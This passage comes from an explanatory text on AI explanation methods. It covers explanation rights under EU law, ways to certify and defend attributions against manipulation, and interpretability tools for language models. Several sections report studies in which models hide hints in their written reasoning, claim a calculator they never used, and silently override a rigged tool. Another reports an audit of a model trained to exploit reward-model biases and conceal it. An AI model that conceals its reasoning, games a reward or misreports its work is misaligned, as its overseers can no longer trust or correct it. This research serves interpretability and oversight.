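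The Court did much of this in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula isn't enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

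The words "actually applied" rule out a report that has nothing to do with the model. Disclosure to an authority also lets someone other than the provider check. But the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, and the provider may have many to choose from.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which was not in the draft that Bordt and colleagues analysed, gives people a right to have some decisions explained. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful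 explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and the article doesn't prescribe any method of explanation.

It is unclear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary. Another firm's guide, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, specifies that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on this reading its date hasn't changed. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a rejected borrower may not be able to use the right effectively until December 2027.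 Until then, the GDPR as interpreted in C-203/22 is the firmer basis for a claim.

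## Defences and guarantees

Some defences against manipulated explanations make an explanation change less under the attacks that researchers have tried. Others come with a certificate, which is a proof that a stated part of the explanation can't change for any input within a stated distance of the original. Most defences protect against changes to the input, but one, projection onto the data manifold, is meant to protect against an owner who alters the model.

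### Explaining a smoother model

In the loan example, applicants A (income 1.01, savings 1.00) and B (income 1.00, savings 1.01) have opposite gradients because the first ReLU switches on abruptly where income passes savings. Softplus switches on gradually. If the bank replaces the first ReLU with a softplus of sharpness β = 10, the income entry of the gradient becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−10(x1 − x2)))

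and the savings entry is 1 minus that. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, has nearly the same effect.

| Explanation | Applicant A | Applicant B | Lipschitz ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| Gradient, softplus with β = 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 5.0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | (0.528, 0.472) | (0.472, 0.528) | 5.6 |

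With softplus, the Lipschitz ratio can't exceed β/2 for any pair of applicants, so a smaller β gives a steadier explanation. Adding more noise also makes SmoothGrad's explanations steadier. Wang and colleagues note that softplus approximates averaging over noise, and matches it exactly for one-layer networks. They also note that SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a smoothed model, whose score is the original model's score averaged over the noise.

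Both methods therefore explain a different model from the one used to make decisions. The softplus version of the lending model gives applicant A a score of 1.07 instead of 1.01. It gives someone with 0.95 on both inputs a score of 1.02, which is high enough for a loan that this person would not get under the original model. The bank can keep the ReLU network for its decisions and use the smooth copy only for explanations, but the copy is a substitute, even though the bank built it from the original model's parameters.

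In a deep network, a copy that replaces ReLU with softplus after training can differ much more from the original. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to sort photographs into ten classes. They measured sensitivity by rescaling each gradient to length 1 and searching for a small change to the image that moves the rescaled gradient as far as possible without much effect on the output. Sensitivity can range from 0 to about 2. When they replaced ReLU with softplus after training, sensitivity fell from 0.61 to 0.00, but accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, no better than guessing. Training with softplus from the start gave a sensitivity of 0.10 and an accuracy of 75%.

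### Keeping only directions that occur in the data

Anders and colleagues' defence against altered models projects the gradient onto the data manifold, which removes the directions that real inputs never take. In their lending example, taxes are always 0.4 times income. Real applicants can differ in sex, or in income and taxes together, so the only directions left are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0.4). The projection keeps the weight on sex and replaces the other two weights by

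(income weight + 0.4 × taxes weight) / (1 + 0.4²) × (1, 0.4)

The original weights were (0.9, 0.1, 0), and the bank's altered weights were (0.9, 400.1, −1,000). Since 400.1 − 400 = 0.1, both sets become (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). For a man with an income of 1, gradient times input is then 0.9 for sex, 0.086 for income and 0.014 for taxes. Sex again accounts for 90% of the total, so the bank's trick has no effect.

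The defence depends on knowing the manifold. Here a tax rule defines it, but for photographs someone has to estimate the possible directions around each image from other images, and errors in the estimate leave the owner some room to manipulate the explanation. Projection also hides which of two equivalent inputs a formula uses, as do Shapley values that use only real cases. A model that uses a protected attribute and one that uses a perfect proxy for it both get the explanation (0.5, 0.5). Projection doesn't help with applicants A and B, because income and savings can vary independently. Every direction is then possible, and the two gradients stay (1, 0) and (0, 1).

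### Training for steadier explanations

Developers can also train a model so that its explanations are steadier from the start. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, minimised the average over the training data of

loss(x) + λ · max size( IG(x → x′) )

where the maximum covers all inputs x′ within a distance ε of x. IG(x → x′) is the integrated-gradients attribution of the change in loss between x and x′, with one number per feature, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

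The result depends on how the size is measured. If the size is the sum of the attributions, completeness makes it equal to loss(x′) − loss(x), and with λ = 1 the whole expression becomes the largest loss within ε. Minimising that is ordinary adversarial training, which protects a model's predictions by training it on the worst small changes to each input. But attributions can cancel when summed. For the lending model's score between applicants A and B, integrated gradients gives −0.005 for income and +0.005 for savings, which sum to zero even though the gradient has flipped.

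Adding up absolute values instead gives 0.01, so cancellation no longer hides the change. The penalty is still indirect, because a model with the gradient (0.5, 0.5) everywhere would also get 0.01, although its explanation never changes.

Chen, Wu and colleagues tested the method on images of digits, clothing, traffic signs and flowers. When they attacked a photograph of a windflower, only 0.1% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for an ordinary network, compared with about 60% for networks trained with the penalty. Their method consistently gave steadier attributions than ordinary adversarial training, and its predictions were about equally robust. The penalty was still much larger than the ordinary loss when training stopped, which they thought suggested that current optimisation techniques didn't fully solve the problem. *FAR* (2020) proposed a general objective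 that includes both this penalty and ordinary adversarial training as special cases.

A simpler version uses only the first step of the integral and penalises the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared such a penalty with several alternatives on ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16.

| Training | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity, ViT-B/16 | Extra computation |
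|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | none |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | none |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | about 4 times the training time |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | a second forward and backward pass |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | none |

They recommend the method in the last row. The learning rate η sets the size of each training step. If the loss has curvature a along some direction in parameter space, each step multiplies the remaining error in that direction by 1 − ηa. Training can therefore settle only where a is below 2/η, so larger steps rule out sharply curved solutions. Flatness in the parameters carries over to the inputs because the first layer multiplies the inputs by its weights, so a small change to an input can have the same effect as a small change to the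 weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a version of this under idealised conditions, including a smooth loss and training that has nearly converged.

The method adds no overhead, but the evidence comes from small photo datasets and from networks trained from scratch. The results also vary widely between images. For example, the sensitivity of 0.10 for ResNet-50 has a reported spread of 0.2.

The benefit also doesn't reliably extend to attention weights, which softmax forces to add up to 1. An attacker can't move attention far if it is spread evenly over many words and can't become concentrated, but can shift it from one word to another if it can concentrate on a single word. Large learning rates let ordinary transformers concentrate their attention more, which makes the weights easier to manipulate. Mehrpanah and colleagues restored the benefit by replacing softmax attention with a form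 whose weights need not add up to 1. Developers can't apply this to an existing language model without retraining it, because the new form can't reuse the model's existing parameters.

Adversarial training has side effects that matter to a bank. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, reviews evidence that adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and widens accuracy gaps between classes. It can also make it easier to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In one study he cites, all six defences tested against adversarial examples increased this risk.

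### Steady maps of the wrong thing

A model can have a very stable heat map that highlights a misleading region. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, raise this objection to earlier training methods and try to control both where the map points and how much it moves. They add three terms to the usual loss:

- A robustness term penalises differences between an image and its attacked copy, both in the class probabilities and in the Grad-CAM maps.
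- A guidance term penalises differences between the Grad-CAM map and a guide map of where the model ought to look.
- A blending term makes similar demands on mixtures of two training images from the same class.

They tested the method on eight sets of photographs, four of them from wildlife cameras. Accuracy under attack was between 42% and 98%, compared with 4% to 39% after ordinary training. On unaltered images, accuracy ranged from 1.1 percentage points lower to 2.6 points higher than after ordinary training. They report that each pass through the training data takes 16% longer with the method.

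The guidance is less convincing. Because expert guide maps are expensive, Chen, Chen and colleagues use a grayscale copy of each photograph instead. The copy shows brightness rather than relevance, so it would steer a model towards a white dog on a dark floor, but towards the floor around a black dog.

Their own test of the method's parts also gave mixed results. Without the guidance term, accuracy under attack was about the same or higher on most of the eight datasets. They measured faithfulness by how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted region is removed, and by how little it falls when only that region is left. Guidance improved the first measure on four datasets and the second on only two. They show three example photographs as evidence that the maps themselves are stable.

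Robustness can still make a gradient more informative. Wang and colleagues prove that if the gradient near an input changes by at most λ times the distance moved, the gradient at the input differs from the gradient at the nearest decision boundary by at most λ times the distance to that boundary. So a steady gradient can't point towards a boundary that doesn't exist, as the lending model's gradient sometimes does. On ImageNet photographs, the difference between the two gradients was 8.48 for an ordinary network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three adversarially trained ones. Part of the drop may only reflect smaller gradients, because the measure doesn't adjust for their size.

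### Certified rankings

The training methods above reduce the changes that a particular attack finds, but a better attack may find larger ones. A certificate rules out this possibility. A simple certificate for Applicant A's gradient holds up to the line where income equals savings, 0.0071 away. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) reports that Lee and colleagues calculated such distances for ReLU networks in 2019.

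Levine and colleagues' own certificate doesn't depend on the network's structure. It applies to any explanation method that gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, once that number has been averaged over normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Let h̄ᵢ be the average for feature i, and let Φ be the function that gives the probability of a standard normal variable falling below a given value. If the input moves by a distance of at most ρ, then Φ⁻¹(h̄ᵢ) can't move by more than ρ/σ. In the worst case, one feature falls by that amount while another rises by it. Feature i is therefore certain to stay ahead of feature j if

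Φ( Φ⁻¹(h̄ᵢ) − 2ρ/σ ) ≥ h̄ⱼ

In the loan example, suppose the explanation gives 1 to the feature with the larger gradient and 0 to the other. With σ = 0.1, applicant A's averages are 0.528 for income and 0.472 for savings, which Φ⁻¹ turns into 0.071 and −0.071. Income stays ahead as long as 2ρ/0.1 is at most 0.142, so ρ can be up to 0.0071, the same distance as before. Smoothing made the numbers steadier, but it can't certify a ranking beyond the point where the ranking changes. An applicant with an income of 1.20 and savings of 1.00 gets a certified distance of 0.141, which is again the distance to the line.

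For images, Levine and colleagues certify how many of the K most important pixels stay in the top K. Suppose K is 10 and the pixel ranked eighth is certain to stay ahead of the one ranked twelfth. Then at least eight of the original top ten remain. This is immediate if none of the first eight pixels leaves the top ten. If one of them does leave, only pixels from the original top eleven can have overtaken it, so the new top ten must be the other ten of those eleven, nine of which were in the old top ten.

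This didn't give useful guarantees for SmoothGrad, even when Levine and colleagues scaled its values to lie between 0 and 1. One reason is that software can only estimate the averages. With the recommended 50 noisy copies of a standard photograph, which has 150,528 colour values, the scaled values of two pixels would have to differ by at least 0.79 for any guarantee to be possible. Using 8,192 copies reduced the sampling error from 0.395 to 0.031, but the guarantees were still too weak to be useful.

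Sparsified SmoothGrad solves this by discarding the sizes of the gradients. In each noisy copy, it gives 1 to a fixed share of the pixels, those with the largest gradients, and 0 to the rest. A pixel's average is then the share of copies in which it received a 1. These averages are further apart, so Levine and colleagues could certify a useful overlap on ImageNet photographs.

However, the certified changes are tiny. Some of Levine and colleagues' results use a distance of 0.03, with colour values from 0 to 1. Changing a single colour value by 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale uses up that distance. Ghorbani and colleagues' attack can change every value by 8 steps. That is a distance of about 12, roughly 400 times as far, so the certificate doesn't cover the attack.

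### Certified pixels

A certified overlap of 80% doesn't tell a radiologist which pixels are in the 80%. Anani and colleagues, who compared 12 attribution methods, certify each pixel separately. They take any attribution method and proceed in three steps:

1. Add noise to the image 100 times, and compute a heat map for each copy.
2. In each heat map, label the top K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
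3. Certify a pixel's label if it is the same in more than a share τ of noisy copies, with allowance for sampling error. Otherwise, give no label.

A certified label remains the more frequent one for every change to the image smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

because the label's share starts above τ and can't fall to one half within that distance. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius is about 0.17. Anani and colleagues mostly used σ = 0.15, which gives 0.10. If the bank used τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.1, applicant A would get no certified label because income has the larger gradient in only 53% of the noisy copies. The applicant with an income of 1.20 would get one, since the share is 92%, and the radius would be 0.067.

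Anani and colleagues compared methods on 100 photographs. When they computed heat maps for the input pixels, they could certify almost none for the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. RISE had the highest share of certified pixels, followed by LRP. Every method did better when the researchers computed the maps at the network's last spatial layer and enlarged them to the size of the photograph.

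Two of those results show that certification is weak evidence of faithfulness. At the last layer of ResNet-18, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had some of the highest shares of certified pixels, but their maps were nearly constant grids and did no better than chance at picking out the right photograph from a grid of four. Deleting the certified pixels sharply reduced the network's confidence, which a deletion test would count as faithfulness. Anani and colleagues attribute the drop to the unnatural pattern of holes.

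The certificate covers only the averaged map of important and unimportant pixels. The original heat map can still change completely, and so can the prediction. Because the averages are estimates, the certificate holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

### Guarantees about the prediction

Another kind of guarantee concerns whether, for a fixed input, the highlighted features are enough to support the prediction. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, treat an explanation as a set of features, such as the 25% of image patches with the highest attributions, and hide everything else. In one example, the patches that LIME selected were enough for a vision transformer to correctly classify a photograph as a loggerhead sea turtle. Revealing three more patches of the photograph changed the prediction to "coral reef".

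An explanation is hard-stable with radius r if the prediction stays the same whichever r or fewer hidden features are revealed. Checking every combination is usually impossible, so earlier work averaged the model's predictions over random masks that keep each feature with probability λ. That method can guarantee stability only up to a radius of 1/(2λ), which is two features when λ = 0.25. Masking this heavily also makes the classifier less accurate.

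Jin and colleagues instead define soft stability as the share of these combinations that leave the prediction unchanged. They estimate it by testing N random combinations. The estimate is within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Running 738 tests is enough to keep the error to at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however many features the input has. The method works with any classifier and any attribution method. On image classifiers, LIME and SHAP explanations were more stable than gradient-based ones, but on a language model the attribution methods were hard to tell apart.

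Jin and colleagues also use sampling to certify hard stability, but this guarantee is weaker than the name suggests. If 59 random combinations all leave the prediction unchanged, they can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of combinations change it. With 196 patches, of which 49 are visible, there are about 530,000 ways to reveal up to three more. More than 26,000 of these could still change the prediction, and someone looking for a misleading example needs only one. Soft stability is a good measure of what usually happens, but it does not protect against an attacker who chooses the combination.

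### Reasons that fix the decision

Formal explanations give guarantees that do not depend on chance. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose actual values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. The guarantee comes from a verifier, a program that either proves that no input of a given kind changes the decision or returns one that does.

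A simple search starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. For applicant A, it could go as follows:

1. Keep income at 1.01 and let savings take any value from 0 to 2. The verifier looks for a score of 1 or less, which would mean a refusal.
2. If savings are below 1.01, the score is 1.01. If they are higher, the score equals savings. No refusal is possible, so savings can stay free.
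3. Free income as well. With zero for both inputs the score is 0, so income has to stay fixed.

Applicant A's sufficient reason is therefore "income is 1.01". Savings of 1.00 wouldn't be enough, because an applicant with those savings and no income is refused. A refused applicant with 0.90 and 0.80 has a sufficient reason that contains both features, since a high enough value of either would lead to approval.

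The search finds a minimal reason, but not always the smallest one. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has either a high income or both high savings and a long employment record, and an applicant meets all three conditions. If the search lets income vary first, it gives savings and employment as the reason, although income alone would have been enough. Finding the smallest reason requires comparing different combinations.

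Step 2 was easy because the lending model has only two regions to check, but large networks can have far more. Wang and colleagues point out that finding the exact nearest decision boundary of a piecewise linear network is NP-hard, so every known method can take extremely long in the worst case. A verifier that checks a sufficient reason faces a similar problem, and the simple search runs the verifier once for every feature. A standard photograph would need 150,528 runs if each colour value counted as a feature, or 196 if the developer grouped the pixels into Jin and colleagues' patches. In 2023 Bassan and Katz proposed a way to approximate minimal explanations for neural networks. Two years later, Jin and colleagues still described research on certified explanations as emergent.

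The length of a reason also depends on what values the free features can take. If the free pixels in a photograph can show anything, including static or another animal, almost every pixel may have to stay fixed to guarantee the label. Limiting each free pixel to small changes gives shorter reasons, but they guarantee the label only for nearly identical photographs.

A sufficient reason can also be correct without being stable or unique. Applicant B's sufficient reason is "savings are 1.01", so two nearly identical applicants still get different explanations, both proven correct. An applicant with an income of 1.20 and savings of 1.10 has two sufficient reasons, because either value alone secures the loan. The bank can choose which one to report, and a verifier would confirm either.

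## Explanations from inside language models

AttnLRP and attention weights explain a language model's output by scoring the words of the prompt. They don't show what the model computed from those words before it answered. Several newer methods look for this in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. People can also read the reasoning that the model writes. These explanations differ in how much they depend on a second network trained to imitate or describe the first.

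### Sparse autoencoders

A single entry of an activation rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give a common explanation: a model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this. It rewrites an activation h as a long list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

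z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b so that ĥ comes close to h while few features are active. The function φ removes weak features, for example by keeping only the k largest.

Training produces features that have numbers but no names. To label a feature, a researcher or a language model looks at the passages that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than a model's. Any label is still a guess from examples, and one feature that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under "Michael Jordan" responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

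The difference h − ĥ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the features miss. The model computes with h and never uses z, so a sparse autoencoder takes the model's real activations as input but explains them through a substitute representation.

The cut-off in φ can also make features unstable. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for each of an activation's two entries and keeps only the larger. It turns (1.01, 1.00) into (1.01, 0), and (1.00, 1.01) into (0, 1.01). A different feature is active, although the activation has moved by only 0.014.

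### Features after a one-word change

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much changing one token can alter the features of a whole text. They tested Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They took 200 pairs of unrelated texts, such as a business headline and a sports headline, from each of four datasets. They compared texts by top-k overlap, with k set to the number of features active in the second text of the pair. Most pairs started with an overlap below 30%.

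In each trial, Li and colleagues replaced one token of the first text or added one at the end, and they averaged the results over all positions. An untargeted change was meant to make the features as different as possible from the original ones, and a targeted change was meant to make them resemble those of the second text. They describe the results for the larger Gemma model on one dataset in most detail, and report similar trends for the rest:

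- After untargeted changes, the text shared only about 20% to 30% of its top features with the original.
- Targeted changes nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text.
- When the aim was to switch a chosen feature on or off, over 60% of the features could be changed. For switching off, the figure was about 90%.
- Features with the lowest activation could not be switched on, probably because many of them never activate for any text.

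When a language model replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap with the original list of features also fell, to between 66% and 73%. However, none of the individual features that Li and colleagues tracked switched on or off, so a few strong features may survive ordinary rewording even when the full list changes.

The features might have changed because the model's own activations did. To check this, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property of a text from the activations. They then measured how many percentage points the probe's miss rate rose after the one-token change.

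| Dataset | Property | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | harmful request | +2.3 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| AG News | business headline | +1.8 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| SST2 | positive sentiment | +4.5 | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Art & Science | art or humanities | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the changes did not substantially alter the model's internal representations, but the probe supports a narrower claim. It is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so it detects movement in only one direction, and the activation could have moved far in others. Measuring the distance between the two activations would show whether the autoencoder's output overstated a small change or accurately reflected a larger one.

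Their definition of robustness also assumes that changing one token changes the meaning only slightly. That is usually true of swapping in a synonym, but replacing "always" with "never" reverses the meaning of a sentence, so its features should change.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces one output back through features in successive layers to the words of the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. They build a graph in three steps:

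1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds an activation, whereas a transcoder uses sparse features to predict the output of the model's feed-forward blocks from their input. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to that layer and all later ones.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the feed-forward blocks. The result is called the replacement model.
3. Run the original model on the prompt. Add the difference between the real and predicted outputs back into each layer as an error term, and fix the attention weights at the values they had in that run.

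The features now affect one another linearly. The strength of the link from feature s to feature t is

A = aₛ · w

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w is the rate at which the input to t rises with it. This is gradient times input, applied between features instead of between the prompt and the score. The links into a feature add up to its total input.

The corrected replacement matches the original's output exactly on this prompt only because the error terms make up any difference. Without them, the replacement built with the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for that model's transcoder and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's. A graph can't trace influence back past an error term. In one example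 graph, about 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and the rest from error terms.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit and others estimate the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

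They also compared the influence between pairs of features in the graphs with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They then made the same change in the original and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A claim that one feature activates another nearby is therefore better supported than a claim about the whole path from prompt to answer.

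The graphs show what information attention moved between words but not why it moved. The intervention tests can't correct this omission because they also keep attention fixed.

A graph describes one prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an approximation that holds near a single point. Li and colleagues expect transcoders to be as sensitive to small changes in the text as autoencoders are, but they didn't test this. Outside researchers could test it, since *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) provides open software for building graphs and changing features. The software has been tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

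### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer. This text is part of the computation, because the model uses it as input when producing the answer. But the text may omit information that decided the answer.

Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to the prompt. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 hints that favoured a particular answer, such as example questions whose correct option was always "A". Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points, and the models' written reasoning often justified the wrong answers without mentioning the hint.

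Later models trained to reason at length did better but still left out most hints. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

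The hint test is persuasive because the two versions of the question differ only in the hint. It resembles a deletion test in which the researcher already knows which feature mattered. The hint test can't show whether the rest of the reasoning is accurate, and the rates may differ when a question is too hard to answer without writing out the steps.

Attribution graphs allow a more detailed comparison. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* compares Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning with its graphs. In one case the two matched. When given a wrong solution to a harder problem as the expected one, the model wrote a justification for it, while the graph showed the model working backwards from that solution. Without an expected solution, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph showed that it had guessed. These individual cases don't show how often either kind of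 mismatch occurs.

### Turning activations into text

A second language model can be trained to describe the first one's activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to explain. One copy, the describer, receives an activation and writes a short text. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. They score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

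FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The two copies could have developed a private code that people would misread. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

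But the texts also contain many false statements about the prompt, and training didn't make them less frequent. For example, when given a passage about Korean history, the describer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements about general themes were more reliable than statements about details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes.

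They also tested whether what the descriptions identify affects the output. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". They changed the rabbit references to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's real activation. Many of the completions then rhymed with "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time. Replacing the real activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

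In another test, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model called the tool but reported 491, without mentioning the conflict or any earlier calculation of its own. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

Descriptions may also show when a model represents its situation as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged it if the description of any of those tokens referred to an evaluation. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being tested. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. The rates are useful only for comparison, since flagging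 a transcript for one token in 50 is arbitrary.

### Information from the model or from the describer

The describer is a capable language model, so it can produce a correct description partly by guessing instead of relying only on the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier description methods by withholding the activations and giving the describer only the original prompt. On some of the tasks used to evaluate such methods, the activations seemed to add nothing. Success on those tasks therefore doesn't show that a description reveals anything about the model's internal state.

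Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full prompt would probably also do well on their accuracy tests. Their describer never sees the prompt, which limits what it can infer, but they concede that it could still describe structure that isn't in the activation.

Their audit of a deliberately misaligned model illustrates the difficulty. The model's developers had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They had then taught it to exploit those biases and hide this. The descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, and an automated auditor using them could find the cause of the behaviour without access to the training data. But the describer started as a copy of the audited model, so its parameters already held information from the invented documents.

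That matters for the claim that a particular activation contained the information, but not for an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned. Describers trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward model, which suggests that the activation did play a part. The choice of layer should have mattered less if the describers had relied only on their own memory.

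### Words the model is ready to produce

The Jacobian lens translates activations into words without a trained describer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change to an activation h at one layer affects the model's final layer, at the same token and all later ones. They average these rates of change over 1,000 prompts:

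J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The method applies the model's output step to J·h, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the explanation. They are the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Like SmoothGrad, the method averages gradients, so it describes a general tendency rather than the exact effect on one prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer and rugby components of the activation, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

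The lens selects directions by their effect on the output, which partly explains this success. For a more informative test, Gurnee and colleagues recorded activations when the model was asked about a concept. They split each activation into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder, then scaled both parts to the same size. The lens part made up only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

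The researchers also used the lens to test whether a model can report on its own state. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought and asked what it noticed. When they added the lens direction for "lightning" to the model's activations on the question, the model reported lightning. It named the implanted concept in most trials. A self-report can therefore depend on the model's internal state, although these experiments don't show that a model's account of its reasoning is equally reliable.

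The lens has large gaps. It finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers. It can also miss a property that the model is using. When the prompt asked for the next word of a passage, the model correctly continued in the past tense, but "past" didn't appear in the lens. It appeared only when the prompt asked when the events in the same passage took place, so the explanation depended on the question. Anthropic also reports that when it suppressed the part of the model's activations that the lens can read, the model lost more complex abilities but still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts. Much of the model's ordinary output evidently doesn't depend on anything the lens would show.

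## Whether explanations improve trust, reliance and calibration

A loan officer who uses a model needs to accept its right outputs and reject its wrong ones. Developers often say that explanations help people trust a model, but she is better off not trusting it when it is wrong about an applicant. Even a faithful explanation with a certificate may not help her decide which outputs to accept, and only experiments with people can show whether it does.

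### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people to rate how much they trust a system, for example from 1 to 5. Reliance is a behaviour, measured as the share of cases in which a person follows the model's output. A person's trust is well calibrated if their confidence in the model, or their reliance on it, matches how often the model is right. Overreliance means following a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a right one.

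Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications with a model that is correct on 80 of them. The bank then adds explanations, and her decisions change as follows.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 75 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Outputs followed | 85 | 95 |
| Correct decisions | 85 | 83 |

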